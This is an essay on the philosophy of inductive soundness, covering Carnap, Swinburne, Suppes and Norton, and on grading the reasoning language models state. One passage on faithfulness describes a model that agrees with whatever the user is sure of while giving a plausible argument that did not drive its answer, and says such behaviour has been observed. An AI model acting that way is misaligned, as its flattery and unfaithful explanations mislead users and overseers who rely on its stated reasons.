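# What makes inductive reasoning sound, and how to grade the reasoning a language model states

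## What an inductive argument is and what could make one sound

An inductive argument gives grounds for its conclusion that fall short of proof. A doctor who infers an illness from symptoms is making one, as is a pollster who infers a country's mood from four hundred replies. Either can have every fact right and still reach a false conclusion. Philosophers have a one-sentence test for arguments that amount to proof, but for inductive arguments they have several proposals and disagree about what kind of thing the test should be. That disagreement has recently begun to matter in practice, because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out reasons for their answers, and people who rely on those answers want to know whether the reasons are good.

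### The deductive test

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* defines an argument as a set of statements in which some, the premises, serve as grounds for affirming another, the conclusion. The standard example of a deductive argument is "Socrates is a man; all men are mortal; therefore, Socrates is mortal." A deductive argument is valid when its form rules out true premises with a false conclusion, and sound when it is valid and its premises are also true. If "fish" replaces "man" and "has gills" replaces "mortal", the argument is still valid because its form has not changed, but it is no longer sound because Socrates was not a fish.

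A checker can run the two halves of this test, validity and the truth of the premises, separately. A logician who knows nothing about Greeks can settle validity and leave the premises to a historian who knows no logic. An argument that passes both halves always has a true conclusion. An inductive version of the test cannot guarantee this, and its two halves are harder to separate.

### Why the test does not carry over

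The encyclopedia pairs its deductive example with an inductive one: most Greeks eat olives; Socrates is a Greek; therefore Socrates eats olives. The premises make the conclusion likely, but the argument is invalid because Socrates may be one of the Greeks who don't eat them. A teaching page from Lander University quotes a definition by the philosopher Brian Skyrms: an argument is inductively strong when it is not deductively valid but its premises provide good evidence for the conclusion. A test that demands validity therefore fails every inductive argument, strong or weak.

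Pollock (2012), in *Defeasible Reasoning*, thinks that good reasoning need not be deductively valid, and that David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, should have concluded this instead of worrying that induction was not deductive. Pollock describes a long philosophical tradition that required good reasoning to be deductively valid, and reports that it came under question in the 1960s and is now thoroughly discredited. The requirement was too strict, because it ruled out trusting one's eyes (a white wall can look grey in dim light) and expecting one's keys to fall when one drops them.

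There is no agreed line between deductive and inductive arguments. Many textbooks classify an argument by what the arguer intends, which can put the same words in both categories. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Dom Pérignon is a champagne; so, it is made in France" is deductive when said by someone who knows that champagne comes only from one French region, and inductive when said by someone who uses the word for any fizzy wine. Intentions are also hard to check, especially when the words come from a language model, which may not have any. The dispute matters little for this report, which treats an argument as inductive when its premises are supposed to make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. If they turn out to guarantee it, the deductive test applies.

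Without validity, true premises are not enough to make an argument sound. They must also support the conclusion, which means making it more probable. Otherwise "Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates plays the flute" would count as sound. Support comes in degrees, whereas deductive entailment is all or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) writes the degree of support as a conditional probability, P[C | B] = r, where B is the premises taken together, C is the conclusion, and r is the probability of C given B. On one reading, C is true in proportion r of the possible situations in which B is true. When B entails C, r is 1. As an example of r below 1, the entry gives a poll from February 2004 in which 62 percent of a random sample of 400 registered voters favoured John Kerry over George W. Bush. That result supports, with a probability of at least 0.95, the conclusion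 that between 57 and 67 percent of all registered voters favoured Kerry.

"Support" can mean two things that are easily confused. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle, 2023) distinguishes overall support, how probable a hypothesis is given the total evidence, from incremental support, how much a particular piece of evidence raises that probability. Buying a second ticket in a lottery of a million tickets doubles the holder's chance of winning, but only to two in a million. In the argument "I bought another ticket, so I will win", the premise therefore gives the conclusion incremental support but does not justify believing it.

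A checker also cannot read the degree of support off the form of the argument, as a logician reads off validity. John Maynard Keynes and, with more rigour, Rudolf Carnap tried in the first half of the twentieth century to compute it from the structure of the sentences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers now widely regard the idea as fatally flawed, and a short piece of mathematics (Bayes' theorem) shows where the difficulty lies. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

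P[h | e] = P[e | h] × P[h] / P[e].

The term P[h] is the prior probability, roughly how plausible the hypothesis was before the evidence came in. Nobody has found a way to derive sensible priors from the grammatical form of sentences. Two arguments with the same form can therefore differ widely in strength, and a grader has to know something about the subject to tell which is stronger.

Textbooks call an inductive argument strong if its premises make its conclusion likely, and (though the terminology varies) cogent if it is strong and its premises are true. This definition has two parts, like that of deductive soundness, but it isn't enough to define a sound inductive argument, because a strong argument with true premises can't be relied on to stay good.

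### One more truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of a woman who sees in the morning that the streets are wet and concludes that it rained in the night. She then remembers that the town cleans the streets today, and she notices that the roofs are dry. She should now withdraw her conclusion, but her argument is still cogent by the textbook definition, because the streets are still wet and wet streets still usually mean rain.

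Adding a premise cannot make a valid deductive argument invalid. Logicians call this property monotonicity. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation where all its premises are true. A further premise may rule out some of these situations but cannot add any, so the conclusion is still true in all that remain. If the original argument was sound and the further premise is true, the argument stays sound.

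In an inductive argument, the conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true, so adding a true premise can weaken the support for the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the streets were wet on a hundred mornings, ninety of them after rain and ten after street cleaning alone. "The streets are wet" then supports "it rained" to degree 0.9. Suppose we add the premise that the roofs are dry, which was true on eight of the cleaning mornings and on two of the rainy ones, perhaps because a brisk wind had dried them. It had rained on only two of these ten mornings, so support drops to 0.2, even though the streets were wet on all ten. Support falls because the new premise rules out 88 of the 90 rainy mornings but only two of the ten cleaning mornings.

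Inductive support is therefore non-monotonic. Adding a premise may strengthen it, weaken it or leave it unchanged, and we can't tell which from the original argument alone.

A further truth or belief that weakens or cancels the support is a defeater. Pollock distinguishes two kinds, and the woman at the window has one of each. The dry roofs are a rebutting defeater, because they give her a reason to think the conclusion false. The cleaning schedule is an undercutting defeater, because it removes her reason to treat the wet streets as a sign of rain. It gives her no particular reason to think the night was dry, since it may have rained before the cleaners came. A defeater can itself be defeated. If she learns that the town cancelled today's cleaning, the schedule no longer counts against her argument, and she must weigh the wet streets against the dry roofs.

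A definition of inductive soundness therefore has to account for defeaters, and it is not obvious how. If it leaves them out, the woman's argument counts as sound even after she has seen the roofs. If it instead excludes any argument that has a defeater among all truths, known or unknown, then no inductive argument with a false conclusion could be sound, because the conclusion's falsity is itself a decisive defeater. Soundness would again guarantee a true conclusion, and nobody could tell whether an argument was sound without first finding out whether its conclusion was true. Something in between seems right, such as the total evidence requirement, under which one judges the conclusion on all the relevant evidence one has. But unlike the deductive test, this rule refers to a person, who has beliefs and perhaps obligations about what to believe.

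### Descriptive and normative standards

Some proposals use a descriptive standard, which tests soundness by facts alone. These facts could include whether the streets are wet, how often wet streets follow rain, and whether the woman believes that the roofs are dry. A grader who had the facts could apply the test without judging what she ought to think. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, treats support as something that holds between statements "independently of human desires, beliefs, and thoughts".

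A normative standard is stated in terms of what someone ought to believe, or has good reason to believe. By such a standard, calling the woman's argument sound means that she ought to accept that it rained. Someone who holds this view can agree that the argument meets every item on a descriptive list and still consider it an open question whether she ought to accept the conclusion.

The two kinds of standard may well give the same result in the wet streets example and most other cases, but their defenders would still disagree about what a person asserts when calling an argument sound.

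Psychologists use "descriptive" and "normative" for a different contrast. For them, a descriptive theory is about how people do reason, well or badly, and a normative theory is about how they should. Elqayam and Evans (2011) use the words this way in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, which argues against normativism, the view that a normative system underlies human thinking and is the standard for judging it. A psychologist with a purely descriptive aim might record that people go on believing in the rain after seeing the dry roofs, and try to explain why. By most versions of a descriptive standard of soundness, those people reason badly. Psychologists would probably call both of the standards above normative, because both are used to grade reasoning.

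### Reasoning that a language model writes down

An argument is different from the thinking that leads someone to a conclusion. According to Eagle, logic is about relations among sentences at a moment, while reasoning is a change from one state of opinion to the next. When a language model gives an argument, we need to check whether it is at least close to the process that produced the model's conclusion, whereas most listeners assume such a match when a colleague explains herself.

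A language model's stated reasoning can be a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem before the answer, or an explanation given afterwards. The answer itself comes from a very large numerical computation, and faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects that computation. Suppose a user writes that he is sure it rained last night, mentions that the streets are wet, and asks whether the model agrees. The model replies that wet streets usually mean rain, so yes. This is a reasonable argument, but the model may have been ready to agree with whatever the user was sure of, in which case the wet streets made no difference to its answer. Experimenters have observed similar behaviour in models. Wet streets are equally good evidence of rain in either case, so an unfaithful text can contain a strong argument. Stated reasoning can also be faithful when the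 reasoning it records is very poor.

Non-monotonicity makes stated reasoning harder to grade, because a reader may not see a defeater that the model left out. If the user's message had also mentioned the dry roofs, and the model's stated reasoning left them out, someone who saw only that reasoning would find a true premise and strong support, with no sign that anything was missing. We therefore need to ask what makes an inductive argument sound, and whether a reader can grade its soundness from the text alone.

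## Soundness as true premises with nothing relevant left out

The most natural way to repair the deductive test is to replace validity with support and add a third condition, so that an inductive argument is sound when its premises are true, they support its conclusion, and the arguer has left out no belief that bears on it. All three conditions look like matters of fact, which makes this a descriptive standard. Its best version combines ideas from the philosophers Richard Swinburne, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, although none of them proposed it in quite this form.

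### Two grades of support

Swinburne (2004), in *The Existence of God*, distinguishes two kinds of correct inductive argument. In a correct P-inductive argument, the premises make the conclusion more probable than not. For example, if 70 percent of the inhabitants of the Bogside, a district of Derry, are Catholic and Doherty lives there, then Doherty is probably Catholic. In a correct C-inductive argument, the premises raise the probability of the conclusion but may still leave it improbable. For example, if a hundred ravens from different parts of the world are all black, that raises the probability that all ravens are black. Swinburne doubts that it makes the generalisation more likely than not, because "all ravens" includes ravens from every era, and blackness might be a peculiarity of modern ones.

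He puts this in symbols with a term k for background knowledge, which is whatever people take for granted before the new evidence e turns up. For a hypothesis h, the argument from e to h is

- correct P-inductive if and only if P(h | e & k) > 1/2;
- correct C-inductive if and only if P(h | e & k) > P(h | k).

These inequalities correspond to Eagle's overall and incremental support, with a threshold of one half for overall support. A standard of soundness probably needs both. Suppose k already contains the facts about the Bogside and Doherty's address, and the new premise is that he owns a bicycle. The probability that he is Catholic is still 0.7, so "Doherty owns a bicycle, so he is Catholic" is a correct P-inductive argument. But it fails the C-inductive test, because the new premise doesn't raise that probability. The second lottery ticket raises the chance of winning but leaves it tiny,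 so that argument passes only the C-inductive test.

Swinburne uses "correct" as the counterpart to "valid", and a correct argument can have false premises. He does not use the word "sound", but calls an argument "good" when it is correct and the people disputing its conclusion know that its premises are true. He requires knowledge because he thinks the point of an argument is to get rational people to accept its conclusion, and true premises won't do that if nobody recognises them as true. For example, the argument "if life is meaningful, God exists; life is meaningful; so God exists" is valid, and both premises may be true, but an atheist will deny one or the other. On the descriptive view, the premises need only be true, as in deductive soundness, though some philosophers would settle for acceptable premises.

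### Arguments that collide

True premises and strong support are not enough for soundness, because two arguments can have both and still reach contradictory conclusions. Hempel (1960) named this problem in *Inductive Inconsistencies*. The wet streets the woman sees support, to degree 0.9, the conclusion that it rained. The wet streets and the dry roofs together support, to degree 0.8, the conclusion that it did not rain. All of these premises are true. Sound deductive arguments can't contradict each other in this way, because their conclusions are all true.

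The probabilities don't contradict each other, because each is relative to its own premises, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. But when the woman drops that qualification and concludes that it rained, or that it didn't, she has to decide which premises to reason from.

The answer is that she should go by all the relevant evidence she has. This is the total evidence requirement, and the usual reference for it is Carnap's *On the application of inductive logic* (1947). She should therefore prefer the argument from the dry roofs, because it uses all the evidence in the argument from the wet streets plus one more fact.

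The choice is harder when neither argument's premises include the other's. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes, 1966) gives the example of a man called Jones. Jones is between fifty and sixty, and people of that age have a probability r of living another fifteen years. He is also between fifty-five and sixty-five, and people of that age have a lower probability, s. Together, these facts place him between fifty-five and sixty, and neither r nor s is the probability for that group. Since mortality rises with age, the right probability presumably lies between them, but someone would have to look it up. Meeting the requirement can therefore take more than choosing between the available arguments.

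Suppes calls this the standard solution but distrusts it, partly because deductive logic has no such requirement. He thinks we should be suspicious of a wholly new principle that appears as soon as we move from deduction to induction. But deduction doesn't need the requirement, because validity is monotonic, meaning that adding premises can't make a valid argument invalid. Every deductively sound argument therefore meets the omission clause automatically. This makes ordinary deductive soundness a special case of the three-part definition, which is a considerable point in the definition's favour.

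### What makes a belief relevant

"Relevant" has an exact definition here. Given premises E, a further belief B is relevant to a hypothesis H when

P(H | E & B) ≠ P(H | E).

*Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) gives the example of a die seen by three observers. The first knows only that the die is a regular cube, so for him the probability of an ace on the next throw is 1/6. The second also knows that the die is heavily loaded towards one face, but not which face, so for her the probability is still 1/6. The third knows that the load favours the ace, so for him the probability is higher. The loading is therefore irrelevant to the probability of an ace for anyone who doesn't know which face it favours.

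Two beliefs that are irrelevant separately can be relevant together. Suppose a die's maker loaded it towards whichever face he painted red, and he painted the ace red. An observer who learns only one of these facts has no reason to favour the ace, but an observer who learns both has an excellent reason. A checker who considered an arguer's omitted beliefs one at a time would judge both harmless to omit.

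The definition also counts a belief as relevant if it only moves the probability from 0.810 to 0.811. Hardly any argument would be sound if it had to include every such belief, so a usable standard needs a margin. Swinburne's threshold could supply one by counting an omission as important when the omitted belief would move the conclusion's probability across one half. Some beliefs matter only in combination, so the stated premises should also support the conclusion to about the same degree as all the arguer's evidence taken together.

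### A positive test

Suppose a medical test detects 90 percent of cases of an illness and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy people. Someone argues that a patient is probably ill because the test detects 90 percent of cases and she tested positive. Both premises are true, and the argument looks strong.

If we add the premise that 1 percent of the population has the illness, the conclusion is probably false. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 891 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Of the 981 people who test positive, 90 are ill, so the probability that this patient is ill is about 9 percent.

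Then we learn that someone in her household has the illness, and that 30 percent of people who live with an ill person have it too. Of 1,000 such people, 300 are ill and 270 of those test positive, as do 63 of the 700 who are healthy. Her probability of illness is 270/333, or about 81 percent.

The test is ten times as likely to flag an ill person as a healthy one (0.90 / 0.09), so a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by ten, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, and odds of 30 to 70 become 300 to 70. In Swinburne's terms, the argument from the positive result is correct C-inductive on either background. It is correct P-inductive only if the patient's probability of illness before the test was above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

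Without a base rate, the premises do not determine the probability of illness. A listener who hears "90 percent" and thinks the patient is about 90 percent likely to be ill has in effect assumed even odds of illness beforehand, which the positive result raises to ten to one, or 91 percent. The principle of indifference does not justify this assumption. It treats possibilities as equally probable when the evidence favours none of them, and Carnap shows that it leads to contradictions when people apply it freely. If a ball in an urn is blue, red or yellow, dividing the possibilities into blue and not blue gives blue a probability of one half, but dividing them into red and not red gives red one half and leaves blue with a quarter. Likewise, if the illness has a mild and a severe form, there are three possibilities instead of two, so the patient's prior probability of illness becomes two thirds,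 and the positive result raises it to 95 percent.

Every premise was true throughout, yet the conclusion went from apparently strong to weak and back to strong. The arithmetic is the same whether the arguer forgot the base rate or hid it. Someone who omits both the base rate and the household arrives at 91 percent, fairly close to the 81 percent that all the evidence supports. Someone who includes the base rate and omits only the household arrives at 9 percent. Adding a true and relevant premise made the answer much worse, so an argument can't earn partial credit just for leaving out less.

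Even the 81 percent figure is correct only if the test's error rates are the same for people who live with a sick person as for everyone else. If exposure at home caused the test to flag 45 percent of the healthy people in these households, a positive result would only double the odds of illness, and the probability would be 46 percent.

### Whose beliefs count

"No relevant belief left out" can mean several things, which can give very different results. Suppose the patient's doctor knows the test's error rates and the base rate of 1 percent. She is also convinced, without any grounds, that 10 percent of people from the patient's village have the illness. She hasn't asked about the household, though one question would have revealed the sick relative. The patient is in fact healthy.

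| What the argument must take into account | Probability of illness before the test | After the positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the doctor believes | 10% | 53% |
| Only what she believes justifiably | 1% | 9% |
| That, and what she could easily find out | 30% | 81% |
| All relevant truths | 0% | 0% |

The version that counts everything the doctor believes is the easiest to state without an "ought", because what she believes is a psychological fact. Suppes comes closest to it when he speaks of the total evidence that a person believes to be relevant. But this version allows a prejudice to change the conclusion, and it doesn't fault the doctor for questions she failed to ask.

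Counting only justified beliefs excludes the prejudice. Swinburne's view is closer to this version, because he equates the total evidence with what we know about the world, and a groundless conviction is not knowledge. One problem is that "justified" sounds normative, since calling the belief about the village unjustified seems to mean that the doctor should not hold it. Under this version, the doctor is also still excused for failing to ask.

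If the argument must also reflect what she could easily find out, she is no longer excused. In 1955 Carnap wrote of the relevant information "available to the speaker", which could include a fact the speaker only has to ask for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his inductive logic extends this to evidence available to a scientist's community. How long an inquiry takes is a fact, but whether it counts as easy seems to depend on what is at stake. A doctor about to operate should look harder than one about to recommend a day in bed, and this "should" is again normative.

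If sound reasoning must include every relevant truth, we don't have to decide what the doctor ought to have believed or asked. But one of those truths is that the patient is healthy, so we again have the problem that soundness would guarantee a true conclusion.

These differences also affect how to grade a language model. It is unclear what a model believes, let alone what it believes justifiably, but a checker can read the message it is answering. If the patient's message mentions her relative's illness and the model's stated reasoning gives only the test result and the base rate, the checker can calculate how the omission affected the conclusion. Checking the stated reasoning against the message is a narrower test than any of the four in the table, and much easier to carry out.

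### Support as a matter of logic

The descriptive view also needs support to be a matter of fact. In the medical example, support came from counting cases, but nobody has such counts for many other conclusions. Carnap gave a more general answer by treating support as something one can work out from the premises and conclusion alone. His *On Inductive Logic* describes probability in this sense as a logical relation between two sentences. Swinburne similarly uses "logical probability" for how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, regardless of who calculates it or how clever they are.

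Carnap's 1955 paper shows the method on four balls drawn from an urn, each of them black or white. Each of the sixteen possible sequences gets a starting probability, with the sixteen adding up to 1, and the rest is arithmetic. Suppose the first three balls were black, white and black, in that order, and the hypothesis is that the fourth is black. Only two sequences fit the evidence, BWBB and BWBW, and only BWBB also fits the hypothesis. The support for the hypothesis is therefore the starting probability of BWBB divided by the sum of the starting probabilities of BWBB and BWBW.

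If all sixteen sequences start out equal, this comes to (1/16) / (2/16) = 1/2. Carnap preferred to start with the five possible totals (from no black balls to four), give each a probability of 1/5, and divide that equally among the sequences with that total. BWBB is one of four sequences with three black balls, so it gets 1/20. BWBW is one of six with two black balls, so it gets 1/30. The support is then

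(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/30) = 3/5.

Anyone who follows the procedure gets 3/5, whatever they think about urns. This kind of case is the strongest one for the descriptive view. If all inductive support worked this way, grading an argument would need no judgement about what anyone ought to believe. A grader would check whether the premises are true, find out what else the arguer believes, and calculate whether the premises support the conclusion and whether any of the other beliefs would change the result.

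Its obvious weak point is that the same evidence gave 1/2 by one method and 3/5 by the other, with no mistake in either calculation. Carnap reports that prominent philosophers, including Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein, had proposed the method that treats all sequences as equally probable. He rejects it because a person who used it would never learn from experience. After three black balls in a row, it still gives a probability of 1/2 that the fourth will be black, whereas his own method gives 4/5. Carnap says that learning from experience "guides, or rather ought to guide," inductive thinking. So although the calculation is pure logic, he chose the method by considering how people ought to reason.

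That principle does not single out one method either, since Carnap later found infinitely many that satisfy it. The result also depends on how the balls are classified. His method gives the hypothesis that all four are white a starting probability of 1/5 if the balls are classified as blue or white, but 1/15 if blue is divided into dark and light. Carnap proposed fixing in advance a single classification that includes every property the inquiry needs to distinguish.

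According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap held that logic makes a statement of support true or false only within a framework, meaning a language together with its rules of inference. In 1952 he compared changing one's inductive method to changing a saw or a car that no longer gives satisfaction, but he later favoured choosing a method on more theoretical grounds. *Inductive Logic as Explication* (Sznajder 2018) argues that discovering objective logical relations was not the main function of Carnap's system.

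A defender of the descriptive view can instead say that an argument is sound relative to a given framework. This keeps every statement of support factual, but it also means that two people using different frameworks can disagree about whether an argument is sound and both be right. Many philosophers doubt that a universal logic of induction exists to settle such disagreements. Even if Carnap's larger ambition failed, the medical example would still hold, because its figures came from counting patients.

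### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody could write down everything they believe. Suppes remarks that if we knew Jones personally, what else we know about him might be "beyond imagining". He adds that we forecast the weather without listing our evidence, and that we often make estimates unconsciously when climbing stairs or catching a ball. Statisticians sometimes leave out part of their data simply because using all of it would be too much work.

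An argument needs to include only the information that would change how strongly its premises support its conclusion. The doctor needn't mention that her patient wears brown shoes. She can't be certain that she has included everything relevant, because she would have to check all her beliefs, both individually and in combination, which is impossible. This limits how confident she can be that her argument is sound, but the argument can be sound even if no one has verified it. The same is true of deductive arguments, since people are often unsure whether their premises are true.

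Suppes offers a way to do without the requirement altogether. He is a Bayesian, which means that he takes probabilities to measure how strongly a person believes things. If someone's beliefs at a given moment are coherent (that is, they obey the laws of probability), then her probability for any event already reflects everything she believes that bears on it. For any A and B,

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not-B) P(not-B).

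Once someone is certain of B, P(B) is 1 and P(A) equals P(A | B). On this account, the arguments about Jones go wrong because they mix probabilities from before and after the evidence came in. Before the test, the doctor gives illness a probability of 1 percent. After it, she is certain of the positive result and gives illness a probability of 9 percent. If she has updated on everything she has learned, she needs no further rule.

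This works for evidence that has already entered a person's beliefs. But Suppes himself points out that it leaves open which parts of "the welter of potential information" a person should take in. A driver who gazes sideways at the scenery for forty seconds is irrational even if his beliefs about the scenery are coherent. Suppes thinks a deep account of rationality must say how a creature with given capacities should process the information that reaches it. The doctor who didn't ask about the household made a similar mistake, which we can't detect by checking for coherence alone.

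Another objection is that the beliefs an argument takes into account may be false or unjustified. The truth condition applies to stated premises, but the omission clause also covers unstated beliefs. If false beliefs count under that clause, the doctor's fantasy about the village can make a good argument unsound. The simplest descriptive remedy is to count only her true beliefs, which doesn't require deciding which beliefs are justified. Her belief about the village is false, so it no longer counts, and the probability of illness returns to 9 percent.

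The remedy does not handle luck well. Suppose the doctor has a groundless hunch that someone in the household is ill, and the hunch happens to be right. She says so, adds the 30 percent figure and the test result, and concludes that the patient is probably ill. Her premises are all true, they support the conclusion to degree 0.81, and she has left out no relevant true belief, so her argument is sound by the descriptive definition. A defender can reply that the argument is sound and that only the doctor's way of arriving at it was poor. This reply seems right for grading arguments but less satisfactory for deciding whether to trust the doctor. Swinburne's requirement that the disputants know the premises would exclude the case, but it is stricter than requiring the premises to be true.

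The most serious objection is that the total evidence requirement looks like a norm and could hardly be a theorem of inductive logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap assigned it to the methodology of induction, which deals with how to apply that logic. The probability of rain is 0.9 given the wet streets and 0.2 given the wet streets and dry roofs, and both figures are correct. The calculation doesn't settle which one the woman at the window should use, so she also needs an instruction to go by all her evidence. Swinburne states this instruction as a norm when he writes that, so far as probability is relevant to action, we ought to act on a hypothesis to the extent that the total available evidence makes it probable.

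A defender of the descriptive view can answer that it puts the same content into a definition. "An argument is sound only if the arguer has left out no relevant belief" does not tell anyone to do anything, and whether a particular argument meets it is a question of fact. Similarly, a council sets a speed limit because of how it thinks people ought to drive, but a camera can show whether a car exceeded it. Philosophers may have chosen total evidence because of how they think people ought to reason, but a grader can apply the resulting test without sharing their reasons.

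This answer keeps the test descriptive, but someone could then agree that an argument is sound and still ask whether they ought to accept its conclusion. Similarly, an ambulance driver can admit to doing forty and still ask whether he ought to have slowed down.

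## Soundness as backing by facts about the subject

Carnap tried to make support factual by deriving it from the sentences of the argument, but how much support an argument had depended on which method he chose. John Norton also wants support to be factual, and he treats it as independent of human beliefs. He thinks an inductive argument gets its support from facts about its subject rather than from its sentences, and that these facts differ from subject to subject.

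### Same form, different strength

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both have the form "some As are B, so all As are B", known as enumerative induction. Chemists rely on the first whenever they publish an element's melting point after measuring a few samples. The second is weak because "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such a difference would have solved the problem of induction.

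Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, gives a similar pair of examples. Physicists can measure the mass of a few electrons and infer that all electrons have it, but nobody can weigh a one-ounce gold coin and infer that all gold coins weigh an ounce. He then imagines a world government that has a monopoly on gold coins and mints only sovereigns, very reliably. In that world, weighing one coin would be enough, so the argument about coins would become good without any change in its wording.

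We can't repair the form just by restricting it to classes whose members are uniform. Samples of bismuth are uniform in only some properties and differ in others, such as shape and location, so the restriction would have to specify which properties matter. Without chemistry, we can describe them only as the properties for which the inference works, which is circular.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how serious this difficulty is. Choose some future time T. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before T, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before T. The problem then takes four steps:

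1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All those examinations took place before T, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. Enumerative induction from step 1 gives "all emeralds are green", and from step 2 it gives "all emeralds are grue".
4. Take an emerald that nobody examines until after T. If all emeralds are green, it is green. If all emeralds are grue, it is blue.

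The two arguments in step 3 use the same stones as evidence and have the same form, but their conclusions conflict. A checker who looks only at form has to accept both or reject both, although nobody thinks the second is any good.

We could ban "grue" because its definition mentions a time, but which words such a ban excludes depends on the vocabulary we start from. Suppose we call a thing "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before T, or green and nobody does. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before T, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker the ban would exclude "green". Carnap's results also depended on vocabulary, since dividing blue into dark and light changed his probabilities.

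According to Norton, W. V. O. Quine answered that "green" names a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature, and "grue" does not. That may well be true, but no general account of natural kinds exists that a checker could add to the form. Scientists identify natural kinds by looking at the central terms of their current theories. Restricting the form to natural kinds also doesn't explain why some inferences about natural kinds are much stronger than others.

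### Norton's theory and his three arguments

On Norton's account, the bismuth inference is good because samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties. A few elements, such as sulphur, are exceptions because they have several forms with different melting points. No corresponding fact holds for wax. A fact of this kind warrants the inference, meaning that it makes the step from premises to conclusion good, whether or not the person taking the step knows about it. Norton's slogan is "All induction is local" because no such fact covers every subject.

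Norton's *What Powers Inductive Inference?* (2018) gives three arguments for this theory. The first is that nobody has produced a schema, or general pattern of inductive inference, that works everywhere. Enumerative induction fails, and so does the rule that evidence supports any hypothesis that entails it. Suppose we measure the angles of a triangle and they add up to 180 degrees. Euclidean geometry entails that result, but so does Euclidean geometry combined with Freudian psychology, and the measurement is no evidence for Freudian psychology. Some philosophers add that the hypothesis must be the best explanation of the evidence. But if a controlled study found that prayer heals the sick, a theist might think divine intervention the best explanation, while an atheist would suspect a flaw in the study, because they have different beliefs about what exists.

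Probability theory is the most general of the candidates, but it requires numbers from elsewhere. If all swans are white, the probability that the next swan is white is 1. To work out how strongly seeing a white swan supports the generalisation, we also need the probability of seeing one if some swans are not white, which depends on facts about swans.

The second argument is that when familiar patterns of inference do work, we can find facts that explain why. Probabilities are appropriate for coin tosses because of the physical properties of coins and tossing. They are appropriate for opinion polls if the pollster drew a random sample.

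The third argument starts from the fact that an inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises. Every inductive rule therefore fails regularly in some possible worlds. Suppose people in a town infer from a long run of snowy winters that next winter will be snowy too. The inference is reasonable in a stable climate but not in a warming one, so anyone who makes it is relying on a fact about the climate. A universal rule added to complete the warrant would also fail in some worlds, so using it would mean relying on the fact that ours is not one of them.

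No single fact could back every inductive inference. Mill proposed one candidate, the principle that nature is uniform. Taken literally, the principle is false, since the world varies in most respects. If it means only that nature is uniform in some respects, it is true but doesn't tell us which. Norton argues that joining all the local facts into one enormous fact wouldn't help, because to use it we would have to find the part about the subject at hand and ignore the rest.

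The winter example also shows the difference between bad luck and bad reasoning. In a stable climate, the argument is good even if an occasional winter without snow makes its conclusion false. In a warming climate, the argument is bad even if it happens to snow. Because the theory allows a good argument to have a false conclusion, it avoids a problem that arose when soundness had to take account of every truth.

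Reiss agrees that universal schemas fail but thinks the three arguments are only suggestive, because the failure of past schemas doesn't show that all future ones will fail, and inference could depend on facts without depending on facts alone. The first argument looks weak, as it is itself an induction from the schemas people have tried to those they haven't. The third is much stronger, since it shows that every inductive rule succeeds only if certain facts about the world hold. It leaves open whether the fact that makes a rule succeed also justifies using it, a question several critics press.

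### Curie's crystals

The most detailed case in Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) is Marie Curie's work on radium. She treated several tons of uranium ore residue and carried out thousands of crystallisations to obtain a few tenths of a gram. In her 1903 doctoral dissertation, she reported that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. She meant this to apply to all radium chloride, though she had seen very little of it. In 1913, Ernest Rutherford repeated the claim with equal confidence for radium salts as a group.

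The form of the inference does not explain this confidence. Marie Curie's samples were also tiny, in Paris and prepared by her, and none of that would be true of all radium chloride. Even exact shape generalises poorly. Common salt normally crystallises in cubes, but it can form octahedra if urea is present. "Cube" seems to be a natural kind, so Quine's restriction wouldn't have prevented someone from concluding that all salt crystals are cubes. The crystallographic system, one of seven classes based on a crystal's axes, does generalise. Salt's cubes and octahedra belong to the same system because both have three perpendicular axes of equal length. Crystallographers took generations to find a classification that worked this well.

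A Bayesian analysis does not remove the need for this knowledge. Let H be the hypothesis that all radium chloride belongs to a certain system, and suppose that n samples all do. If H is false, suppose that each sample still had a probability q of fitting, independently of the others. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (1 / qⁿ) × P(H) / P(not-H).

Three samples raise the probability of H from 50 percent to 89 percent if q is 0.5, and to 99.9 percent if q is 0.1. If H starts at 1 percent, the results are about 7 percent and 91 percent. The samples don't determine q or the starting odds. A Bayesian would say that the chemist's background knowledge should settle both. Norton would agree that the background knowledge matters, but he thinks that it warrants the inference by itself and that the formula adds only an illusion of precision.

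The relevant knowledge began with René Just Haüy, who studied crystals around 1800. He thought that each crystalline substance consists of tiny identical blocks, which give it one characteristic form. If that were right, a single good sample would prove the form of every other sample of the same substance, and the argument would be deductive. But some substances have more than one form, such as carbon, which occurs as both graphite and diamond. A weaker principle survived, which Norton calls the Weakened Haüy's Principle: "Generally, each crystalline substance has a single characteristic crystallographic form."

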